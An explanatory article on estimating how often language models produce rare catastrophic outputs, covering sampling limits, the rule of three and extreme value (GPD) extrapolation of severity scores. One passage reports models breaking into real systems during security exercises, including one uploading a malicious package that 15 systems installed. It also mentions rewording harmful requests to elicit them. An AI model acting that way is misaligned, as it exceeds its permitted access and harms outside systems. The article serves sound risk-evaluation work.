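# Estimating the probability of rare catastrophic outputs of language models from limited sampling

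## What is being estimated, and why does ordinary testing run out?

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to a written request, or prompt. Before releasing a model, companies test it for dangerous behaviour, such as giving usable instructions for making a poison. This testing works well for a failure that occurs once in a hundred answers, but a tester who examines ten thousand answers will almost certainly miss one that occurs once in ten million. A model in wide use gives billions of answers, so the same failure happens hundreds of times. The problem is to estimate the probability of such failures from limited testing.

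Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call the general problem low probability estimation. Given a model, a probability distribution over prompts, and a yes/no property of the model's output, the task is to estimate the probability that a prompt drawn from the distribution leads to an output with that property, when the probability is too small for random sampling to measure. They expect such cases because training makes a model behave well on average over its training data, which still allows very bad outputs on very rare inputs. Those inputs can become much more common once the model is in use, particularly if somebody searches for them.

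### How a model produces an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a long series of internal numbers, called activations, and then a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The probability of a token is proportional to exp(z/T), where z is its logit and T is a setting called the temperature. The program draws the next token from these probabilities. Temperature 1 leaves the logits unscaled, lower temperatures favour the top-scoring tokens, and at temperature 0 the program always takes the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy sampling. The program adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

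Anyone who can see these probabilities can therefore calculate the exact chance of one answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. But a harmful answer can be worded in too many ways for anyone to add up all their probabilities. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used the probability of one fixed sentence about making chlorine gas as an easily computed stand-in, and they warn that it may not match the real chance of useful instructions. Measuring that chance directly means sampling many answers and passing each to a grader, which is the person, program or model that decides whether an output counts as harmful.

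Both the prompt and the answer involve chance. Nobody knows in advance what users will type, and the same prompt can get a refusal one time and a harmful recipe the next. Wu and Hilton run their models at temperature 0, so the prompt determines the answer and only the prompt is random. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, instead hold a prompt fixed and study the spread of answers to it.

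Testing each request once can miss most of the requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. Angell and colleagues put 313 openly harmful requests to five small open-weight models, without any jailbreak (a wording designed to get round a model's safety training). With one greedy answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully. With 10,000 answers per request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. Olmo-3-7B went from 0.3% to 17.9%. Qwen2.5-7B tied with Llama-3.1-8B on the greedy test but reached 63.9% with repeated sampling, so one greedy answer per request was not enough to rank the models.

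The grader could also raise a false alarm on any of the 10,000 answers to a request. If it did so once in 10,000 answers on average, it would flag 63% of requests that never got a harmful answer. The Olmo result suggests that the real error rate is much lower. The grader flagged only 17.9% of the requests put to Olmo, so if it misfires about equally often on every model's answers, its error rate can't be much above one in 50,000. False alarms could then explain at most about 18 of Llama's 74 percentage points.

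### A harmful event and a severity score

The grader in that experiment gives each answer one of five severity scores from 0 to 1, with higher scores for worse outputs. Angell and colleagues turn this score into a yes/no event by counting an answer as harmful if it scores 0.75 or above.

In practice, an estimate of the probability of a catastrophic output is always an estimate of the probability that a grader's score passes a chosen threshold. Most of the arithmetic below is about this event, but recording only whether a score passes the threshold discards information. A tester who records only "not harmful" ten thousand times can't distinguish a model whose worst answer scored 0 from one that often scored 0.5. Such near misses are almost the only evidence available when the event has never occurred. Moving the threshold also changes the probability being estimated.

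### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

The elicitation probability of a prompt is the probability that a single sampled answer to it shows the harmful behaviour. If 30 out of 10,000 sampled answers are harmful, the estimate is 0.003. Jones and colleagues found that many prompts have elicitation probabilities above zero but below 0.01, including prompts that the model nearly always refuses.

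A second quantity, called the behaviour frequency, is the fraction of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold. With a threshold of one half, it includes only prompts that produce the behaviour more often than not, and excludes a prompt that produces it one time in a thousand.

Worst-query risk is the largest elicitation probability among a given number of prompts. It tends to rise as the number of prompts grows.

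Aggregate risk is the probability of at least one harmful output when each of n prompts gets one answer. If the prompts have elicitation probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the first answer is harmless with probability 1 − p₁, the second with probability 1 − p₂, and so on. The model draws its answers independently, so the chance that all of them are harmless is the product of these terms, and

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) ⋯ (1 − pₙ).

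When every pᵢ is small this is very nearly 1 − exp(−(p₁ + p₂ + ⋯ + pₙ)), so what matters is the sum. Many tiny risks can add up to a near certainty even though no single prompt looks alarming. Angell and colleagues give the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm. The expected number of harmful outputs is then one a day. (The chance of at least one on a given day is 63% rather than 100%, since some days bring two or three and others none.)

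Two hypothetical models show how much these quantities can differ. In the "diffuse" model, every prompt has an elicitation probability of one in a million. In the "concentrated" model, one prompt in a million produces the harmful output every time, and the rest never do.

| Over a million random prompts | Diffuse model | Concentrated model |
|---|---|---|
| Average elicitation probability | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
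| Fraction of prompts above one half | 0 | 1 in a million |
| Worst-query risk | 1 in a million | 1 if a bad prompt turns up (63% of the time), otherwise 0 |
| Aggregate risk, averaged over the draw of prompts | 63% | 63% |

A test that takes one answer per prompt can't distinguish the concentrated model from the diffuse one, however many prompts it uses, but the difference matters a lot to a developer. Anyone who learns the concentrated model's bad prompt can get the harmful output at will, and the developer can block that prompt. The diffuse model has no such prompt to learn or block, and a user who wants the harmful output needs about a million attempts.

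All of these numbers except the elicitation probability depend on the input distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and prompts in use come from the same distribution. They acknowledge that this is often false, and that using data from a trial release only partly fixes the problem, because what people ask changes over time. The sheer number of prompts involved also makes testing difficult, even when the assumption holds exactly.

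### How quickly naive sampling fails

The obvious way to estimate a probability p is naive sampling: draw n prompts at random, answer each once, and report the fraction of harmful outputs. The estimate is right on average. Its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/n), and dividing by p gives the relative error, which for small p is about

1/√(np).

A tester who draws n samples, each with probability p of failure, should expect to see np failures. With 100 expected failures, the typical error in the estimate of p is 10% of the true value; with one, it is 100%. Measuring a one-in-a-million probability to within 10% therefore takes about 100 million samples.

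When the expected number of failures in the sample is below one, the method stops giving useful information. Suppose the true probability is one in a million and the tester draws 10,000 samples. 99% of the time, the tester sees no failures and estimates the probability as zero. The other 1% of the time, the tester sees a failure and estimates one in 10,000, which is a hundred times too high. As Wu and Hilton point out, an estimate that is almost always zero can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

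In one experiment, researchers used brute force to measure the probabilities of outputs as rare as one in a billion, running about 4.3 billion random inputs through each model on each input distribution. This was feasible only because the models were tiny, with one to four layers. Even so, an output with a probability of one in a billion would appear only about four times, so the estimate would have a relative error of nearly 50%.

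### The rule of three

A clean test does still put a ceiling on the failure rate. If each sample fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failure in n samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would be a 5% fluke:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

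If 10,000 samples contain no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. That is compatible with 300,000 failures in a billion uses, or with none. Certifying a rate below one in a billion at 95% confidence takes about 3 billion samples with no failures, or about 4.7 billion if there is one failure. Jones and colleagues put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, and a set of 1,000 with no failures supports an upper bound of only 0.3%.

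The samples also have to be independent, both in the choice of prompts and in the answers drawn for each prompt. Suppose 100 prompts are each answered 100 times and all 10,000 answers are clean. For failures that depend on the prompt, the rule applies with n = 100, not 10,000, so the ceiling is 3%. If 3% of all prompts were of the concentrated kind and failed every time, a draw of 100 prompts would still miss all of them about one time in twenty. Repeated answers give more information about the 100 prompts sampled, but almost none about the prompts left out.

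Testers can sometimes save samples by narrowing the input distribution. Suppose that one message in 100,000 asks for instructions for a certain poison, and that the model gives them only to people who ask. To hold the overall rate below one in a billion, the model must fail on fewer than one in 10,000 of those requests, which takes 30,000 clean samples to show instead of 3 billion. This approach works only if the tester knows how common the requests are, the test requests resemble real ones, and no other prompts produce the harm. The last condition is hard to defend for a behaviour such as sabotage, because nobody knows which prompts would trigger it.

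### How much use a model gets

By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, or roughly 29,000 a second, according to UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. It had a little over 700 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users, who would send a little over 4 billion messages a day at the same rate per person. The true number may well be higher, because OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start.

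Software makes heavy use of models too. Google's model APIs, which let other programs call its models, handled nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October 2026, according to Rijo (2026) in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, up from about 22 billion in July, according to Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026). The October rate is about 46 trillion tokens a day. If a typical request used 10,000 tokens (an assumption, since requests vary enormously), that would be about 4.6 billion requests a day. Both companies spread their traffic over several models, so the count for any one model is lower.

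Testing 10,000 samples without a failure can't exclude a failure rate of 3 in 10,000, which would mean 1.2 million failures a day at 4 billion answers a day. A rate of one in a billion would mean four failures a day. Certifying that lower rate would take 3 billion clean samples, which is most of a day's ChatGPT traffic, and every answer would have to be graded. A new version of the model would need its own set of samples.

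### Going beyond the samples

Nobody can draw enough samples to estimate the probability of rarer events by sampling alone. One option is to extrapolate from cases that are milder or more likely than the catastrophe. The peaks-over-threshold method fits a curve called the generalized Pareto distribution to the worst severity scores observed and extends it to worse scores. Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the test prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities to the worst prompts in a much larger batch. Both estimates depend on the tail continuing in the pattern that the test data suggest.

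Another option is to sample in a way that makes the harmful output common. In importance sampling, the tester draws from a substitute distribution or model that fails often, then reweights each result to estimate the probability under the original. Multilevel splitting reaches the rare event through a series of less rare stages. Importance sampling doesn't require assumptions about the shape of the tail, but the substitute must produce actual failures. Wu and Hilton note that this requirement makes the method at least as hard as searching for inputs that break the model.

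Researchers also want a method that works when a search for examples of the failure finds none, so they try computing the probability from the model's internals. They record activations or logits on ordinary prompts, fit a probability distribution to them, and calculate how often that distribution would produce the rare output. This method doesn't require an example of the failure, but the fitted distribution must be accurate in a region where the researchers have no data.

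## How does peaks-over-threshold extrapolate beyond the worst output seen?

Peaks-over-threshold comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with the largest values in a set of observations. Civil engineers were among its first users, because a sea wall has to withstand floods higher than any on record. *An Introduction to Statistical Modeling of Extreme Values* (Coles, 2001) gives the example of an engineer who has ten years of sea-level measurements and must build a wall to last a hundred. A tester with 10,000 graded outputs and no catastrophe among them has a similar problem. The tester must estimate the chance that an output's severity score will exceed s, the level above which it counts as a catastrophe, using the highest scores observed so far, all of which are below s.

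### The limit theorem for maxima

Write F(z) for the probability that a single score is at most z. The largest of n independent scores, Mₙ, is at most z only if all n of them are, so

P(Mₙ ≤ z) = F(z)ⁿ.

A tester who knew F would need nothing more, but estimating F from the sample and raising the estimate to the nth power works badly because the power magnifies small errors. With n = 10,000, lowering F(z) from 0.9999 to 0.9998 cuts the chance that no score passes z from 37% to 14%.

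The alternative is to find out which shapes F(z)ⁿ can take when n is large, whatever F happens to be. Coles traces this idea to a 1928 paper by Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett. Boris Gnedenko published the full proof in 1943, as Piterbarg and Rodionov (2021), in *Certain Modern Developments in Stochastic Extreme Value Theory*, recount. Suppose that for some constants aₙ > 0 and bₙ the distribution of (Mₙ − bₙ)/aₙ approaches a fixed limit as n grows, and that the limit does not put all its probability on one value. Then, apart from a shift and a stretch, the limit must be

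G(z) = exp(−(1 + ξz)^(−1/ξ)), where 1 + ξz > 0,

or exp(−e^(−z)) in the case ξ = 0. The result resembles the central limit theorem, by which averages of many observations approach a normal distribution almost regardless of what is being averaged. For maxima there is one extra number to find, the shape parameter ξ (the Greek letter xi), and its sign sorts distributions into three groups. Statisticians call each group a domain of attraction.

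| Domain | Shape | Tail of the original distribution | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet | ξ > 0 | Heavy: falls roughly like the power x^(−1/ξ), with no upper limit | F(x) = exp(−1/x), with ξ = 1 |
| Gumbel | ξ = 0 | Light: falls faster than any power | Exponential, normal |
| Weibull | ξ < 0 | Stops at a finite upper limit | Uniform between 0 and 1, with ξ = −1 |

### From maxima to exceedances

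To use this theorem directly, a tester would divide the outputs into blocks and keep only the highest score in each. That wastes data, since the second-highest score in one block may be higher than the highest in another. Peaks-over-threshold keeps every score above a high threshold u.

The distribution of these exceedances follows from the theorem for maxima in a few lines, which Coles sets out. For large n, F(z)ⁿ is close to the limit shape with some location μ and scale τ. Taking logarithms gives

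n log F(z) ≈ −(1 + ξ(z − μ)/τ)^(−1/ξ).

High in the tail F(z) is close to 1, so log F(z) is close to −(1 − F(z)), and the probability of a score above z is

P(S > z) ≈ (1/n)(1 + ξ(z − μ)/τ)^(−1/ξ).

Now divide the value of this expression at u + y by its value at u. The 1/n cancels, leaving

P(S > u + y | S > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ), with σ = τ + ξ(u − μ).

This is the generalized Pareto distribution (GPD). When ξ = 0 it becomes the exponential distribution, exp(−y/σ). The shape ξ is the same as for the maxima and does not depend on the threshold u. The scale σ measures how far scores typically exceed u, and it changes with u unless ξ is zero. If ξ is negative, no score can exceed u − σ/ξ.

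August Balkema and Laurens de Haan published the theorem for exceedances in 1974, and Pickands reached it independently in *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics* (1975). Pickands presented it as a way to estimate the probabilities of extremely large future observations. The method requires a condition that all common continuous distributions satisfy.

It may seem surprising that so few shapes are possible. de Haan (1971), in *Weak Limits of Residual Life Times*, gives an argument that makes it less so, using a light bulb that has already burned for t hours. Suppose that for large t the bulb's remaining life, suitably rescaled, has a fixed distribution, and let R(x) be the chance that it exceeds x. A bulb that lasts a further y hours is simply an older bulb, so its remaining life must have the same distribution after another rescaling. From this de Haan derives

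R(x + y + cxy) = R(x)R(y)

for some constant c. If c = 0, the only solutions are exponential: an old bulb has the same prospects as a new one. If c is positive, the solutions are R(x) = (1 + cx)^(−α), because (1 + cx)(1 + cy) equals 1 + c(x + y + cxy). That is the GPD again, with c = ξ/σ and α = 1/ξ. (de Haan considers only bulbs with no maximum lifetime, which excludes negative c.) For severity scores, the threshold takes the place of the hours burned. If the exceedances settle into any stable pattern as the threshold rises, the pattern has to reproduce itself at every higher threshold, and only the GPD does.

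### Accuracy at a finite threshold

The theorem describes only the limit as the threshold rises, and it doesn't bound the error at the threshold a tester uses. That error can be very large, even for a normal distribution.

Suppose the scores follow a standard normal distribution and a catastrophe is a score above 5, which has a probability of 2.9 in ten million. Suppose also that the tester has unlimited data, so there is no sampling error. Because the normal distribution belongs to the Gumbel domain, the tester could reasonably fit an exponential tail with the same mean as the exceedances. The tester could also fit the GPD that matches both their mean and their variance. The table gives the estimated probabilities of a catastrophe, per ten million outputs.

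| Threshold | Exponential tail | GPD | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% of scores | 163 | 0.0004 | 2.9 |
| Top 0.1% of scores | 10 | 2.2 | 2.9 |

At the lower threshold, the exponential estimate is 57 times too high and the GPD estimate is too low by a factor of nearly 8,000. The matched GPD has ξ = −0.13, which limits scores to about 5.2, just above the catastrophic level. More data at the same threshold would not help, but raising the threshold to the top 0.1% leaves the GPD estimate only about 25% too low. The tester then needs 500,000 outputs instead of 10,000 to collect 500 exceedances.

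The extrapolation also depends on the tail behaving the same way above the observed data as within it. Gupta and Deo (2026), who use a related theory to simulate extreme events in *An Extreme Value Perspective on Learning Stress Laws*, warn that their method may fail when the mechanism behind extreme values changes with level, or when different parts of a mixture dominate at different extremes. Peaks-over-threshold has the same weakness. If a separate kind of failure produces only scores far above anything in the sample, the exceedances contain no evidence of it, and the fit will look as good as if that kind of failure didn't exist.

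### Fitting the tail step by step

With n scored outputs, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Choose a threshold u.
2. Count the k scores above u, which gives k/n as the estimate of P(S > u), and subtract u from each to get the exceedances y₁, …, yₖ.
3. Fit ξ and σ by maximum likelihood, that is, find the values under which the observed exceedances would have been most probable. A computer searches for the pair that maximises −k log σ − (1 + 1/ξ) Σ log(1 + ξyᵢ/σ), subject to every 1 + ξyᵢ/σ being positive. When ξ = 0 the expression is −k log σ − Σ yᵢ/σ.
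4. Check that the fitted distribution resembles the exceedances.
5. Compute the probability of a catastrophe:

P(S > s) = (k/n) × (1 + ξ(s − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ),

or (k/n) × exp(−(s − u)/σ) when ξ = 0. If ξ is negative and s lies at or beyond u − σ/ξ, the estimate is zero.

A simpler method of fitting shows more plainly which feature of the data determines ξ. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, who use peaks-over-threshold to train trading strategies that avoid extreme losses, set

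ξ = (v − m²)/(2v),

where m is the mean of the exceedances and v their variance. (This version requires ξ below one half.) In an exponential distribution the variance equals the square of the mean, so ξ comes out as zero. More spread than that makes it positive and less makes it negative. A few very high scores can therefore move ξ considerably, since they contribute most to the variance.

The fourth step usually uses a quantile plot, which plots the ordered exceedances against the values expected under the fitted distribution. If the fit is good, the points lie near a straight line. Coles regards a good fit as necessary but not sufficient for extrapolating, since the plot covers only scores that have already occurred. Formal tests have the same limitation. Pérez Mendoza and Godin's program tries a series of thresholds and uses the raw sample instead of the GPD if a test rejects the fit at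 all of them, but they note that passing the test doesn't show that the exceedances follow a GPD exactly.

Engineers often turn the calculation round. They fix a probability and ask what level goes with it: the "hundred-year flood" is the height that the water exceeds once a century on average. The level that scores exceed once in m outputs, called the return level, is

xₘ = u + (σ/ξ)((mk/n)^ξ − 1),

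or u + σ log(mk/n) when ξ = 0. For a language model, this gives the severity to expect about once in a billion answers.

### Choosing the threshold

Raising the threshold u makes the GPD a better approximation but leaves fewer exceedances to fit. The choice of u is therefore a tradeoff between bias (error in a consistent direction) and variance (how much the estimate would change with another sample). According to Coles, the standard practice is to use the lowest threshold at which the GPD is still a reasonable approximation.

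The danger of going too low is that the answer becomes more precise and less accurate at the same time. Coles shows this with the highest sea levels at Venice in each year from 1931 to 1981, using a method that takes the top few values of each year instead of a threshold. With one value a year, the estimated location of the annual maximum is 111.1 centimetres, with a standard error of 2.6. With ten values a year it is 120.4, with a standard error of 1.3. The standard error halves while the estimate moves by several times its size. (The model fits these data poorly even with two values a year, so the number of values can't be the only trouble.)

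Two kinds of graph help with the choice. The mean-excess plot shows, for each possible threshold u, the average amount by which scores above u exceed it. If the GPD holds above some threshold u₀ and ξ is less than 1, then for every higher threshold this average is

(σ₀ + ξ(u − u₀))/(1 − ξ),

where σ₀ is the scale at u₀. This is a straight line in u: flat for an exponential tail, rising for a heavy tail and falling for one with an upper limit. The tester looks for the point from which the plot is straight. The other graph, the stability plot, shows estimates of ξ from fits at many thresholds, and usually of σ − ξu as well. Both should stay constant, apart from sampling noise, once u is high enough.

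Reading these graphs takes judgment. Coles applies them to 48 years of daily rainfall, 17,531 days in all. The mean-excess plot is curved up to about 30 millimetres, roughly straight from there to 60, and then drops sharply. Only six days were wetter than 60 millimetres, so even if the pattern settles down only after that point, there is too little data there to fit a model. Coles chooses 30, which leaves 152 exceedances. The stability plots support this choice because the estimates change only slightly at higher thresholds, relative to their standard errors.

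### A worked extrapolation

Suppose a tester has scored 10,000 outputs on a continuous scale with no built-in maximum, and 500 of the scores exceed the threshold u, so the estimate of P(S > u) is 0.05. If the fitted scale σ is 1 and a catastrophe is a score above u + 10, the estimated probability of a catastrophe depends on the shape parameter ξ.

| Shape ξ | Chance that an exceedance passes u + 10 | Probability of a catastrophe | Catastrophes in a billion outputs | Typical worst score in the test | Score exceeded once in a billion outputs |
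|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 | 0 | None | u + 4.8 | u + 8.3 |
| 0 | e^(−10), or 1 in 22,026 | 2.3 in a million | About 2,300 | u + 6.6 | u + 17.7 |
| 0.1 | 2^(−10), or 1 in 1,024 | 49 in a million | About 49,000 | u + 9.3 | u + 48.9 |

Raising the shape parameter ξ by 0.1 can change the estimate from a catastrophe that is impossible to one that occurs thousands of times in a billion outputs, and raising it by another 0.1 can multiply that number by more than twenty. The extrapolation therefore depends heavily on how precisely the tester can estimate ξ.

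Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, which applies the method to the toxicity of language models' outputs, gives the standard formula. For a large number of exceedances k, and provided ξ is above −1/2, the standard error of the maximum-likelihood estimate is

(1 + ξ)/√k.

With 500 exceedances and ξ near zero, the standard error of ξ is 0.045. A fitted value of 0 therefore has a 95% interval from about −0.09 to 0.09, which nearly reaches the values of ξ in the table's other two rows. If the true value were 0.1, an ordinary significance test would reject ξ = 0 only about 60% of the time, so one data set of this size can hardly distinguish the three cases.

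If σ stays at 1 and ξ moves from the lower end of that interval to the upper end, the estimated probability of a catastrophe rises from about 2 in a trillion to 38 in a million. This range somewhat overstates the uncertainty, because a sample that gives too high a ξ tends to give too low a σ, and the two errors partly cancel (in the rainfall data, the correlation between the two estimates is about −0.7). Allowing for this narrows the range to between roughly 4 in ten billion and 23 in a million, still a factor of about 60,000. The uncertainty in P(S > u) hardly matters by comparison, since 500 exceedances determine it to within about 4%.

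Estimates of the tail's shape improve slowly with more data. Zhou calculates that a tester needs at least 1,570 exceedances from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 between the shapes of two models' tails, at the usual 5% significance level. With the threshold at the top 5% of scores, that means about 31,400 outputs per model. Detecting a difference of 0.05 takes four times as many. Another option is to assume the shape instead of estimating it. Jones and colleagues' forecasts from the riskiest test prompts assume a Gumbel-type tail. This removes the uncertainty about ξ, but it introduces an error like the one in the normal example if the tail has not yet settled into that form.

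Even this wide range improves on the rule of three, because its top is about one-thirteenth of that rule's bound of 300 in a million. The improvement depends entirely on the GPD remaining accurate out to u + 10, which in the middle row of the table is about three and a half units past the worst score the tester is likely to have seen.

### Experience with rainfall and share prices

Hydrologists have long modelled exceedances of high thresholds, at first using only the exponential distribution. In 1990, Anthony Davison and Richard Smith worked out the statistics of fitting the full GPD. Extreme value methods are now common in insurance, finance and wind engineering.

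The method can go wrong even on the rainfall data, which suit it well. From the 152 exceedances of 30 millimetres, Coles estimates ξ = 0.184, with a standard error of 0.101, and σ = 7.44. The estimated hundred-year level, the daily rainfall exceeded once a century on average, is 106.3 millimetres. The usual 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from 65.6 to 147.0. The 48 years of records already contradict the lower end of this interval. Daily rainfall exceeded 65.6 millimetres six times in that period, whereas the expected number for a hundred-year level is about 0.5.

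The interval is flawed because it treats the uncertainty as symmetrical. The records contain plenty of moderate rainfall, which is strong evidence against low values of the hundred-year level, but they contain very little evidence against high ones. The profile likelihood gives a better interval. For each candidate level, the tester finds the best fit that has exactly that hundred-year level, and keeps the candidate if that fit is not much worse than the best overall. The resulting interval, 81.6 to 185.7 millimetres, excludes the implausible low values and extends almost 40 millimetres higher than before. For a catastrophe estimate the upper end is the one that matters, so a tester who uses the symmetrical interval is likely to understate the risk.

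The tail is harder to estimate for share prices. In 1,303 daily changes of the Dow Jones index, Coles finds 37 above a threshold of 2% and estimates ξ at 0.288, with a standard error of 0.258. This estimate is compatible with either an exponential tail or a very heavy one. The large changes also come in clusters, which casts doubt on the simple model because it assumes independent observations.

These applications extrapolate a fairly short way past the data. Estimating a hundred-year rainfall level from 48 years of data extrapolates by a factor of about two in time, and even the better interval spans more than a factor of two in rainfall. The middle row of the worked example describes an event that occurs once in 440,000 outputs, 44 times the sample size. For a one-in-a-billion event, that factor would be 100,000. Coles defends extrapolation because some decisions require it and no rival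 method has a better justification, but says it rests on "unverifiable assumptions". Coles also advises treating measures of uncertainty like the intervals above as lower bounds, because they are calculated as if the fitted model were correct.

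## What must be true of a model and a severity score for the extrapolation to hold?

The range in the worked extrapolation, from 4 in ten billion to 23 in a million, is valid only if the fitted curve describes the right quantity all the way out to the catastrophe. For severity scores of a language model's outputs, that requires six things:

1. The catastrophe lies further along the same scale as the mild failures in the sample.
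2. The score varies continuously and can keep rising.
3. The samples are independent.
4. Test prompts and prompts in use come from the same input distribution.
5. The tail has a single source.
6. The grader makes mistakes less often than the catastrophe occurs.

A tester can at least partly check or repair most of these conditions. The exception is the assumption of a single source, which no analysis of the same outputs can confirm.

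### A common scale for mild failures and catastrophes

A hundred-year flood is a larger version of the floods that happen every year, but a catastrophic output may not be a higher-scoring version of ordinary outputs. A toxicity score, for example, measures how abusive the wording is, and a correct recipe for a nerve agent can be polite. The recipe would score close to zero, so the upper tail of the toxicity scores can't be used to estimate how often the model produces one.

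Even among abusive texts, a higher score may not mean greater harm. Zhou reports three outputs of one model that a toxicity classifier scored almost identically. A profane complaint about a football club scored 0.9951, a murder threat in a piece of fiction scored 0.9956, and an account of passengers swearing at each other scored 0.9978.

A better score measures progress towards the particular catastrophe. For poison instructions, it could be the number of necessary steps the answer gets right, and for a model that operates a computer, it could be the money lost or the number of machines damaged. Even with such a score, mild and severe outputs may come from different processes. If low scores come from clumsy refusals and high scores from failing to refuse at all, the spread of the low scores is poor evidence about the high ones.

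A sensible severity scale doesn't guarantee a warning either. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which the company's models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. In the one that most worries Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic considers the incidents more severe forms of behaviour it had already reported, such as an earlier model's search for users' credentials, but its pre-release audits gave no warning of this severity. The exercises were connected to the internet by mistake, and Anthropic had never tested its models in an exercise with such mixed signs of simulation and reality. The severity of the outcome depended on the opportunity as well as on the model, and milder cases in other settings could not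 show what the model would do with that opportunity.

The tester must also decide what score a catastrophe would get, although no output in the sample scores close to that. In the worked extrapolation with ξ = 0, raising that score from u + 10 to u + 12 divides the estimate by 7.4.

Nor does ξ belong to the model alone. Suppose a score S has the exponential tail P(S > z) = e^(−z), so that ξ = 0. A grader who reports e^S instead would rank every output in the same order, but

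P(e^S > t) = P(S > log t) = 1/t,

which is a very heavy tail with ξ = 1. A statement that a model "has a heavy tail" therefore means little without the score.

### A score that can keep rising

Angell and colleagues used a grader with only five grades, so with the threshold at 0.5, an exceedance can only be 0.75 or 1. The top grade covers everything from a usable scam letter to a usable weapon design, so the data contain no information about how much rarer the weapon design is.

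Rounding is harmless when the steps are small compared with the scale σ, as when rainfall is recorded to a tenth of a millimetre and σ is 7.44 millimetres. A five-grade scale is far too coarse, but if the grader is a program, the tester can often use the number it computes before rounding. Human graders can judge which of two outputs is worse, and a statistical model can turn many such comparisons into a continuous score with no fixed maximum.

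A continuous score can also saturate. Many automatic graders return a number between 0 and 1, and Zhou found that one model's toxicity scores clustered just below 1. The GPD can describe a bounded score with a negative ξ, but the upper limit is then a property of the grader, and outputs can keep getting worse after the score stops rising.

The usual fix is the logit transform, which replaces a score s with log(s/(1 − s)). This stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the entire number line, so 0.9 becomes 2.2, 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.999 becomes 6.9. It preserves the order of the scores, so it can't correct a grader that ranks outputs wrongly. The football complaint, the murder threat and the quarrel become 5.3, 5.4 and 6.1, and the quarrel still ranks highest. The transform also can't separate outputs with the same score, and it makes a score of exactly 1 infinite.

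Removing the score's upper limit may not be enough to make the GPD fit well. Zhou also tried an unbounded score, based on how improbable each output was under another language model, and the GPD fitted that one badly too.

### Independent samples

Test prompts often come in groups that tend to succeed or fail together, such as fifty prompts made by filling in one template in different ways.

Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, which made 7,725 prompts. They used a random 30% of these prompts to forecast the risk of the other 70%. The chance that all 25 rewordings of a request fall in the 70% is only about one in 7,500, so nearly every request in the 70% also had rewordings in the 30%. Their accurate forecast therefore shows that the method can predict the risk from new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than predicting the risk from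 new requests.

The rewordings could behave very differently from the original prompt, though. When the model Phi-4 was asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the researchers estimated the probability of a harmful answer at about one in a million, compared with 19% for the worst of the 25 rewordings. A stricter test would keep each prompt and its rewordings on the same side of the split.

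Statisticians measure this kind of clustering with the extremal index, θ (the Greek letter theta). For independent scores, the largest of n is at most z with probability F(z)ⁿ. When neighbouring scores depend on each other, *Extremal Indices in the Series Scheme and their Applications* (2020) defines θ as the number between 0 and 1 for which, at high levels z,

P(Mₙ ≤ z) ≈ F(z)^(θn).

The maximum of n clustered scores behaves like the maximum of θn independent scores, where 1/θ is the average number of exceedances per cluster.

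An example shows where θ comes from. Let V₁, V₂, V₃, … be independent, each with distribution function G, and let each score Xᵢ be the larger of Vᵢ and Vᵢ₊₁. Every very high V then appears twice among the scores. A single score is at most z with probability F(z) = G(z)². The largest of n scores is the largest of n + 1 V's, so it is at most z with probability G(z)^(n+1), which is close to F(z)^(n/2). Hence θ = 1/2, and clusters contain two exceedances on average.

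*Limitations of the Generalized Pareto Distribution-based estimators for the local dimension* (2024) points out that the limiting distribution of the exceedances doesn't involve θ, so even with clustering, the fitted GPD still estimates the probability that a single output passes the catastrophic level. But clustering makes the estimate less certain than it looks. If 500 exceedances come in clusters of 25 near-identical scores, they carry about as much information as 20 independent ones, and the standard error of ξ rises from 0.045 to about 0.22.

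Clustering also changes the aggregate risk. Suppose a tester expects three catastrophes in a billion answers. If they occur independently, the chance of at least one is 95%. If they come in clusters of ten, the chance is only 26%, but when any occur, there are usually about ten.

The standard remedy is declustering. With measurements in time order, the analyst chooses a gap length and treats a cluster as finished once that many consecutive observations fall below the threshold. The analyst then keeps only the highest observation in each cluster and fits the GPD to those (*Using extreme value theory to evaluate the leading pedestrian interval road safety*, 2023). Too short a gap leaves some dependence, and too long a gap wastes data. The analyst must also estimate the probability of passing the threshold from the number of clusters instead of the number of exceedances, according to *A lightweight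 framework for characterising extreme precipitation events in climate ensembles* (2026).

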